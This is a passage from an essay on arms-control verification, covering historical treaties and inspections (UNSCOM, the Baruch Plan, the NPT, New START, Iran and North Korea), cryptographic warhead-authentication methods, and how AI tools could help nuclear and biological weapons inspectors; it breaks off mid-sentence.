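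States can sometimes verify an arms limit without inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies and newspapers. The same powers never agreed to limit armies or air forces, because civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could have monitored them. Britain opposed such inspections partly because its military stocks had run dangerously low. If France had learned of this "bareness of the cupboard", as one minister called it, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

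The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can make inspections tolerable. The mobile missiles it covered could evade satellites, so the two sides needed inspectors, but they dropped "anytime, anywhere" access. Permanent inspection covered only one production site in each country, and a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had been hiding waste and incompetence more than vital secrets.

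That change of mind suggests that the maximum depends on both the technology and who is judging the risk. According to the New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leadership, can create uncertainty that makes agreements between adversaries possible.

Coe and Vaynman also apply their argument to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which they say allowed close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of military bases. This is overstated, because the IAEA could request access to any suspicious site, though settling a dispute over access could take up to 24 days. The slow procedure still supports their point that Iran would tolerate less access to its bases.

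### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

An international inspectorate could in principle solve the problem by telling governments only whether a state complies. In Iraq, American intelligence undermined this solution by using UNSCOM, the United Nations inspectors, for its own purposes.

The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein while UNSCOM was searching for Iraq's weapons. Drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman write that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Even the inspectors' legitimate work was dangerous for Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the security organisation that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him.

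American officials admitted in January 1999 that spies had worked under the inspectors' cover. In March *The Washington Post* reported that, without UNSCOM's knowledge, the Americans had also hidden equipment in its camera network to intercept Iraqi military communications. The inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British aircraft bombed targets that included Saddam's security services.

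The disclosures confirmed part of what Iraq had alleged for years and gave Russia a strong argument for removing UNSCOM's chairman, as it wanted. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body that employed its own staff instead of borrowing experts from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted tips from intelligence services but insisted on giving them nothing in return. Iraq did not readmit inspectors until November 2002.

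Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections to protect Saddam, not because it still had weapons. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether particular requests threatened the regime, which supports this argument. But Iraq had lied about real weapons until 1995, so the inspectors had good reason to be suspicious.

They dismiss the common view that Saddam kept up the uncertainty to deter Iran. But Saddam told an American interrogator in 2004 that he had worried about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses. This motive fits their theory well enough if Iran replaces the United States as the enemy that might exploit what inspectors saw.

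Their conclusion that full transparency would have prevented the 2003 war is harder to accept. The inspectors who returned in 2002 entered Saddam's palaces and found no banned weapons in them, and the United States invaded anyway.

### Distinguishability and integration

The conflict between transparency and security is much worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use, and it determines how much inspectors need to see. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors would also see.

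Vaynman and Volpe applied these ratings to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves since about 1760. Some technologies changed category over time, so there are 29 cases.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Cases | Prediction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2 | Few obstacles to agreement | Long-range missiles after 1970 |
| High | High | 16 | Agreement with little or restricted inspection | Tanks |
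| Low | Low | 6 | Agreement with intrusive inspection | Nuclear technology |
| Low | High | 5 | No workable agreement | Anti-satellite weapons |

Long-range missiles became easier to control as they came to look less like space rockets. In 1964 a proposed freeze failed, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both and rejected the inspections that the United States wanted. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while larger space rockets took off from well-known launch sites. The two powers signed the first strategic arms limitation agreement in 1972 without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement, whereas Vaynman and Volpe stress the growing difference between missiles and space rockets, which an American intelligence estimate described in 1971. Both changes happened in the same years, so it is hard to tell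 which mattered more.

Tanks are easy to tell from tractors, but they are kept on bases full of other military equipment. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed inspectors to count the tanks but limited when and where inspectors could go.

Nuclear inspectors need to look closely because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspecting nuclear plants reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its nuclear industry's secrets, but it did not mention wider military risks.

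Anti-satellite weapons pose both problems, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. In three rounds of failed talks in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might in principle reveal the use of spacecraft as weapons, but would disclose too much about American military and civilian satellites.

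Military chemical technology is hard to distinguish from civilian, and almost every industry uses chemicals, while few soldiers handle chemical weapons. Companies therefore had more to lose from inspections than most armies did, and they pressed for the trade-secret protections now in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian uses of biotechnology as hard to distinguish throughout the period they study, and biotechnology as widely integrated from 1953, when the molecular biology revolution began. This puts biological weapons in the same category as anti-satellite weapons, and they consider the biological ban flawed because nobody can verify it. Their account fits the American rejection of the verification protocol in 2001, when the United States objected that the protocol would be weak at detecting violations and would expose secrets. The 1953 date is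 debatable, because antibiotics and vaccines were already large industries by then, but commercial genetic engineering began only after states had agreed on the ban.

The theory explains the known record reasonably well, but the record is not a hard test of it. Vaynman and Volpe knew how negotiations had ended when they rated the technologies, and only two cases fall in the category with the best prospects. For the two mixed categories they predict "modest" prospects, which is consistent with either success or failure. They did leave out components such as semiconductors, which nobody has tried to ban, even though including them would have made the results look stronger.

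### Instruments that reveal less

If a machine could answer the inspectors' question without showing them anything else, states could tolerate much more inspection. Most research on such machines concerns nuclear warheads. An inspector who studied a warhead closely could learn how to build one, which would breach the NPT if the inspector came from a country without nuclear weapons.

An information barrier, as a UK government paper explains, is a device that takes a measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows inspectors only "pass" or "fail", not the measurement. For example, it could measure the radiation from a closed container and show a green light if the container holds the type of plutonium used in weapons.

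Both sides have to trust the device. The owner of the warhead worries that the device might secretly record data, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged it to show green every time. One remedy is to build several identical devices, use one at random and let the inspectors take another apart. If the owner has rigged five out of ten, the chance that inspectors use a rigged device and dismantle an unrigged one is 5/10 × 5/9, about 28 per cent. Dismantling more devices lowers this chance.

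A green light also shows only that an object has the properties the device measures. A lump of plutonium in a box could pass the test, so a state could hand over lumps for destruction and keep its warheads.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a whole warhead against a reference warhead. It is based on the zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The inspectors send a beam of neutrons through the warhead, and detectors behind it count how many get through at each point. Those counts would normally form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the owner secretly loads each detector beforehand with a count chosen so that adding the expected count gives the same total at every detector.

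Suppose that a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a certain detector. The owner loads that detector with a count of 700 beforehand, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The owner loads all the other detectors to reach 1,000 as well, so the inspectors see the same count on each one. If a fake lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector, its total is 1,150. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32, so an excess of 150 is obvious.

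The owner might try to load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes, so they must prepare two supposedly identical sets. The inspectors then choose which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the one they are testing. A cheating owner has at most a 50 per cent chance of passing each test, and about a 3 per cent chance of passing five.

Researchers at Princeton demonstrated a version in 2016 with aluminium and steel cubes, but no treaty uses it yet. The inspectors also need a reference warhead they know is genuine. They might get one by taking the warhead from a deployed missile picked at random, on the assumption that a state would not arm its own missiles with fakes.

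These techniques can authenticate a warhead that its owner presents, but they cannot find hidden ones. They also work best when the object itself is illegal or subject to a limit. A DNA sequencer could report only whether a sample contained a listed germ, without revealing a company's own strains. But laboratories may hold listed germs for lawful research, so inspectors would still need to look around the laboratory after a positive result.

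## What happens when a great power refuses

Better instruments do not help inspectors if a government keeps them out, and nobody can easily force a great power to let them in. The United States faced this problem in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons and proposed an international body to own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. That proposal is the closest governments have come to creating an enforcer with both a narrow purpose and real power.

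### An international owner for nuclear plants

The proposal began as a technical study for a committee that the American secretary of state set up in January 1946 under the diplomat Dean Acheson. The committee's technical advisers included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The advisers concluded that inspectors alone could not prevent countries from diverting their nuclear industries to weapons, because most steps towards a power plant are also steps towards a bomb. They recommended that an international authority run the dangerous plants itself.

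Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), gave the authority power to:

- control the world's supplies of uranium and thorium;
- manage every plant that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and own what it produced;
- carry out all research on atomic explosives, which would be forbidden to everyone else;
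- license and inspect less dangerous work, such as research reactors, which countries could keep.

International ownership would have made violations much easier to recognise. Today's inspectors have to work out whether a country's enrichment plant serves reactors or bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would have been illegal, whatever its purpose. The authority would also have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country could seize most of them.

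The technical advisers saw the authority as a warning system, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. They reasoned that a government that seized a plant on its territory would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat. In that time, other countries could go to war with it using conventional weapons. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months.

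### Punishment without a veto

Baruch thought a warning was not enough and wanted the treaty to set penalties in advance. The speech named five offences, among them possessing an atomic bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and deliberately obstructing its work. Under the United Nations Charter, any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a punishment, so Baruch demanded that the veto not apply to these offences, arguing that a bomb could be used before a debate was over.

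Acheson's committee and its advisers had unanimously opposed adding penalties, apparently because they thought penalties were unworkable in the political climate of 1946. The demand also reversed American policy. During the Charter negotiations, the United States had supported the veto because it did not want the Council to send American forces into action without American consent.

Removing the veto would have changed less than Baruch implied. The authority would have had no army, so punishing the Soviet Union would still have meant finding countries willing to fight it. The change would have mattered more for smaller countries, since no great power could have blocked action against one of its allies.

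### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, answered on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and a committee would work out how to check compliance. He rejected any weakening of the veto, and in July he rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

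Each plan left one side exposed during the transition. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit foreign surveyors and managers while the United States kept its bombs until an unspecified later stage. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building their own. Truman told Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm. That month, the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

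It is unclear whether Soviet leaders would have accepted any plan. According to the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Soviet scientists were working urgently on a bomb. It is also unclear whether the American government was ready to give up its own bombs. It had sent most of its wartime army home, and one historian whom Wu cites thought that by January 1947 Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked".

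On 31 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American plan. The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent it back. The Soviet position later softened a little. In 1947 Soviet negotiators accepted that the control body could decide some matters by majority vote, and Wu thinks the American side missed a chance to find out which matters. A parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand records a later Soviet offer to bring the ban and the controls into force at the same time. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet nuclear test.

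Wu faults the American planners for designing a system that would work technically while giving little thought to whether the Soviet Union could accept it. The criticism is fair, but a more acceptable plan would still have had to settle which side would disarm or open up to inspection first. The veto drew more attention at the time, but the advisers' original version, which had no penalties, did not settle this either.

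### What the nuclear powers kept

The NPT of 1968 required much less of the strongest states. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and the United States. They promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline and provides for no inspections to check that they comply.

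The five recognised nuclear powers do not have to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered a list of civilian plants, and the IAEA selects a few of them to inspect. Each can leave plants off the list or remove them later for reasons of national security. The United States and Britain made the first such offers in 1967, largely because West Germany and Japan feared that inspections would disadvantage only their industries.

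According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), another five states have no NPT commitment to forgo nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, North Korea left, and South Sudan, which has no nuclear programme, has not joined since becoming independent in 2011.

| | Baruch Plan | NPT and IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs enrichment and reprocessing plants | An international authority | Governments and companies |
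| Existing arsenals | Destroyed at an unspecified stage | Five states keep theirs |
| Who judges a violation | The Security Council, without a veto | The IAEA's Board, made up of 35 governments |
| Who punishes it | The Security Council, without a veto | The Security Council, with a veto |

### From a finding to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who informs the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct it and reports the breach to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the IAEA's technical help, which is a mild penalty for a state that wants a bomb.

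Findlay found that no case up to 2015 followed this procedure closely. He says every case was politically controversial because governments with different interests and allegiances make the final judgement. He does not want an automatic procedure, because the evidence is often ambiguous and diplomacy may achieve more than a strict rule.

The Security Council has no duty to act on what the Board sends it. To impose sanctions or authorise force, it must first decide that the situation threatens international peace.

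| State | Non-compliance finding | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Condemned the breach the next month; Iraq was already under sanctions and UN inspection |
| Romania | June 1992 | Nothing |
| North Korea | April 1993 | Urged it in May 1993 to stay in the NPT; imposed sanctions in October 2006 |
| Libya | March 2004 | Welcomed its decision to disarm |
| Iran | September 2005 | Demanded a halt to enrichment in July 2006; imposed sanctions that December |
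| Syria | June 2011 | Nothing |
| Iran | June 2025 | Debated the case in October 2026 |

The 2005 finding against Iran is the only one that led the Council to impose new sanctions within two years. Romania and Libya had reported themselves, so the Council had no reason to punish them. Russia protected Syria, and also used its veto to end the investigation of chemical attacks there.

### North Korea leaves

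In March 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice ran out. In October 1994, it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years.

The 1994 Agreed Framework collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil deliveries. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required notice in 1993. The treaty's members have never agreed whether the withdrawal was valid.

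The IAEA's Board reported North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed it in April but took no action, because China opposed even formal criticism. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Council agreed on sanctions in less than a week. By the end of 2017 it had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year.

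A panel of experts had monitored the UN sanctions on North Korea since 2009, naming the ships and companies that broke them. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, although 13 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it and China abstained. The panel had been investigating North Korean arms shipments to Russia for the war in Ukraine, so the veto ended an inquiry into Russia's own conduct. The sanctions remain in force because they have no end date. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, have since set up their own monitoring team, which has no UN mandate.

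Inspectors exposed North Korea's false nuclear declaration in 1992, fourteen years before its first nuclear test, so other governments had plenty of time to act. SIPRI estimated that North Korea had about 50 warheads in January 2025.

### The invasion of Iraq

The United States rejected the inspectors' findings in Iraq. The Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in November 2002, and inspectors returned later that month. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, told the Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites the agency had found no sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Documents that supposedly showed Iraq buying uranium from Niger were not authentic. The IAEA also found it unlikely that aluminium tubes cited by American officials were meant for centrifuges.

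Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and missiles in Iraq, had found no stockpiles, but he estimated that resolving the remaining questions would take months. Britain, Spain and the United States sought a Security Council resolution to clear the way for an invasion. They dropped it after failing to find enough votes and after France said it would veto it. The United States and Britain invaded on 20 March 2003 without the Council's approval.

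American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. Supporters of the war had one good argument about inspections, that Iraq readmitted the inspectors only because American troops were gathering near its borders. But that pressure was working. By the time of the invasion, inspectors had access throughout the country and were supervising the destruction of missiles that exceeded the permitted range.

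### The 2015 deal with Iran

Iran's case shows how much the great powers can achieve together and how one of them can undo it. Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council passed four rounds of sanctions on Iran, with Russian and Chinese votes. Western governments added stricter sanctions, which cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half.

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges and agreed to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of them for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kg of it. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. In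 return, the Security Council suspended its sanctions.

The negotiators also found a way around the veto. If any participant complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A permanent member could veto that vote, so Britain, France or the United States could restore the sanctions alone, even if Russia and China objected.

The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018. He objected that the main limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles, and that Iran had lied about its past weapons work. Renewed American sanctions threatened foreign companies that traded with Iran, and most large European firms left the country.

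Iran kept to the limits for another year and then exceeded them in steps. It began enriching to 20 per cent in January 2021, then stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and began enriching to 60 per cent that April. The larger stockpile and the loss of monitoring both came after the American withdrawal, though critics of the deal can say that Iran's steps showed how quickly it could resume its programme.

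Britain, France and Germany used the special procedure in August 2025, and the Council's sanctions on Iran returned in September. The procedure overcame the veto, as its designers had intended. However, Russia and China declared the move legally void. China buys most of Iran's oil, and sanctions have little effect on a country whose main trading partners do not apply them.

### The attacks on Iran and the loss of access

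The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June. The Security Council had not authorised them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls them illegal, while Israel and the United States described them as self-defence. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a new law. Its reasons, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), were the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and safety concerns.

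On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a second war against Iran, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and other senior officials. The fighting was still going on in September, when the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, addressed the Council on 27 October and asked Iran for immediate access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that many saw the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China hold vetoes.

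By November inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. The only plant they had visited in the previous quarter was the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA was also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that its inspectors had never visited. The Associated Press reported that Iran had told the agency about the plant shortly before the strikes of June 2025, and that inspectors had been due to visit on the day the strikes began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

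Britain, France, Germany and the United States blame Iran for the halt in inspections. In a joint statement on 19 November, quoted in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), they said that no technical obstacle prevents access to the sites, that inspectors are ready to return, and that the IAEA Board should worry about a stock of highly enriched uranium that nobody has checked for a year and a half.

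Iran's envoy, Reza Najafi, replied that the attacks caused the problem, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It also complained about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran says it will resume full safeguards when conditions allow, and President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered inspections as part of a wider agreement.

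Iran's account explains the loss of access but not the Board's original finding in June 2025, which concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites and came before the first bomb fell. Still, Iran's fear of further attacks is reasonable, and it creates a problem that the safeguards system was not designed to handle. Telling inspectors exactly where the Isfahan plant is might also give Iran's enemies a target. This argument is much weaker for the bombed sites, because their locations are already known.

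### What bombing achieved

The attacks of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. They probably set the programme back, but also ended the monitoring that would have shown by how much.

Earlier attacks had mixed results. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq lost its reactor but started the secret enrichment programme that inspectors discovered in 1991. Syria is not known to have tried to replace the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. It had depended on North Korean help, while Iraq had its own scientists and plenty of oil money. Iran in 2025 was much more like Iraq in this respect, since it had spent decades training engineers who could rebuild.

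### The end of New START

The United States and Russia also inspected each other's bases under New START, a treaty in force from February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries carried out 328 inspections in all.

Those inspections mattered because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads inside a missile. The United States, for example, has about 400 Minuteman missiles that carry one warhead each but were designed to carry three. From above, a force with 400 warheads would look the same as one with 1,200. Under New START, Russian inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, though the Americans could keep the warheads covered.

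Baker found no known major failure of New START's verification system as of 2023, but the inspections ended for other reasons. Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In August 2022, during talks on resuming them, Russia barred American inspectors, saying that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors away. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the numerical limits. The United States then stopped sharing most of its data too.

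In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump turned the offer down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Two days later, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

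Russia blames Washington for the end of New START. Its envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said the United States wanted to be free to enlarge its arsenal (Sputnik, *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). The American government wants a new agreement that includes China. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) supports that aim because China is projected to have 1,500 warheads by 2035, which a treaty between two countries would not limit. This concern is reasonable, but it does not explain why the United States could not have kept the old limits while it sought wider ones. Russia's complaint also leaves out its own decision to stop the inspections.

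On 19 November 2026 the Chinese, Russian and American presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without concrete results.

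The INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, had the same weakness. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited. Russia denied it and kept the missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The United States had detected the violation, but could try to end it only through persuasion or an arms build-up of its own.

### What the great powers achieved together

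Much of arms control's success came from the great powers' support, so these failures don't necessarily mean that it would work better if those powers had less control over it. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT and presented identical drafts in August 1967, during the Cold War and the Vietnam War. They also helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Soviet Union generally required its allies to return used reactor fuel, which kept them from extracting plutonium, and in 1985 it persuaded North Korea to join the NPT by offering it power reactors.

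The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes acted together against another country. In the summer of 1977, a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet government told the United States, which confirmed this with its own pictures. Under pressure from both governments and several others, South Africa called off the test. It later built six bombs in secret but dismantled them around 1990, as apartheid and the Cold War were ending.

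President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine do. Great-power cooperation is only part of the reason, since American alliances, the cost of a bomb and a lack of interest in having one also contributed. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the export rules and the sanctions would hardly have existed without that cooperation.

The two superpowers found it easier to cooperate on the NPT because they gave up so little. The treaty let them keep their arsenals and discouraged competitors, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required them to give up their most powerful weapons and admit foreign managers. Other countries resent the exemption for existing arsenals, but without it there would probably have been no worldwide ban.

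This support was also selective. From 1969 the United States stopped pressing Israel to give up its undeclared nuclear weapons. In the 1980s it kept sending aid to Pakistan, which was building a bomb, because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. China gave Pakistan a bomb design. Both governments opposed the spread of nuclear weapons in general but made exceptions for countries they needed.

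Even when the great powers agreed, they could not always stop a weapons program. All five permanent members voted for every round of sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests during those years, and the last was by far the most powerful.

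## What an AI inspector could detect

An AI inspector would only observe and report, leaving the response to governments. It could not have stopped North Korea's nuclear tests, because governments had known of the violation for years. It would be useful where inspectors missed a violation or were slow to confirm one, but how useful depends on why they missed it or were slow.

### Reviewing film and accounts

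The IAEA has too few inspectors for the evidence it collects. About 870 people work in its safeguards department, and about 275 of them regularly inspect sites, according to an IAEA bulletin. That is roughly one inspector for every five locations. *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review* reported that inspectors at some facilities have spent several working days reviewing a single month of video.

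AI already helps nuclear inspectors review footage. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that the centre, which is the European Commission's research service, built for Euratom's inspectors. Over six months of footage, the tool cut the number of events they had to review from 700 to 11.

*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that needs a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because plants differ and few labelled pictures of nuclear equipment exist. Each model combines a general image-recognition system with a small program that sorts pictures into relevant and irrelevant. The software selects the most informative pictures for an inspector to label, then applies those labels to similar pictures.

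The 98 per cent figure measures how much effort the tool saves, not its probability of detection. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still finds everything that matters, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Genuine footage also contains few or no known thefts, so testing on it can show that the tool recognises a fuel cask, but not that it would recognise a theft disguised as maintenance.

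Newer systems may need less training. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of general models that handle both pictures and text, which let a reviewer search footage by typing a description. In a training exercise, the software processed the images overnight and the team presented the results on the last day.

Faster review could also lead to earlier alarms. *Deep Learning Systems for Increased Safeguards Surveillance Review Productivity* proposed analysing pictures as they reach IAEA headquarters. This would matter most for plutonium metal, which a state could turn into bomb components well before the IAEA's one-month detection deadline.

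More intelligence would not improve the yearly material balance at a large reprocessing plant. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, comparing the balance with a threshold is the best possible test for a loss. Even a superintelligence that saw only the balance would miss nearly every 8 kg theft unless it accepted frequent false alarms. To detect more thefts without those false alarms, it would need better instruments or other evidence.

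Better analysis would not entitle inspectors to visit more places, because the Chemical Weapons Convention limits how many routine inspections a country must accept.

### Combining scattered records

Evidence of a secret programme is often scattered across sources such as customs records, scientific journals and satellite pictures. People can read only a fraction of it, so an AI inspector should help a great deal. The IAEA already uses AI to find and rank relevant public information, according to its 2025 report on a workshop with outside experts, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*. *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets* describes a model that picked out most of the structures of interest in satellite pictures, with some false positives. An analyst would still have to work out what each structure is for.

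An AI could also look for changes that only show up across several records. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* suggests watching for a sudden shift in a laboratory's purchases, or for an active research centre that stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

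Trade data looks especially promising, since purchases of growth medium exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. The main obstacle is that governments and companies hold the records, and an AI could analyse only those it was given. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, for example, have not agreed to give the IAEA even their notices of refused exports.

Uneven data would also bias the results. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review, 74 of the 113 states that submitted annual reports under the biological weapons ban restricted access to them. An AI trained only on public reports would scrutinise the most open countries and overlook the others. Members could partly solve this by giving an AI the restricted reports, which they can already read themselves, but that would not help with states that submit no report.

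### Closed sites and ambiguous biology

When a government refuses access, an AI can make better use of what is visible from outside. It could compare every satellite picture of the tunnels at Isfahan and notice traffic that an analyst had missed, but the pictures would not show whether the containers inside still held uranium. In Syria, it might have ranked the suspected chemical weapons sites by likelihood. It would have been more useful after the government fell, when inspectors received about 50,000 pages of documents.

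Biological weapons work may have no physical signature that distinguishes it from medicine. An inspector would then have to infer intent, which is difficult because, as NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* observes, the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about it. In September 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. It judged these cases partly by technical signs, such as whether the work involved germs that could cause a pandemic. It also considered the user's country, the credibility of the user's institution and any attempt to hide identity or location. In one case its model, Claude, supplied information because the research explicitly aimed to weaken a germ.

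An AI inspector would use much the same clues as a human investigator. However, an AI company can also see the questions a scientist asks a model while planning an experiment, which inspectors never could. That evidence exists only if the scientist uses a monitored model, and a government can run its own model.

AI could also examine orders for synthetic DNA. Many screening systems compare orders with lists of known dangerous germs, so they can miss a new or altered sequence, much as the chemical schedules missed novichok. A model that predicts what a sequence does could flag such an order before a company fills it. But a vaccine laboratory may order the same sequence as a weapons laboratory, so someone would still have to establish the order's purpose.

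### The American proposal of 2025

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead other countries in enforcing the ban on biological weapons, with the help of "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise because the United States had rejected the ban's verification protocol in 2001. Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on biological weapons. According to The Trench, neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan.

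The United States then encouraged other countries at the General Assembly's disarmament committee to join the initiative (SIPRI, *Biological weapons and health security threats*). It held a lunchtime event for diplomats in Geneva on 15 December. Its flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first of three questions for discussion.

Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, named several possible uses of AI at the event:

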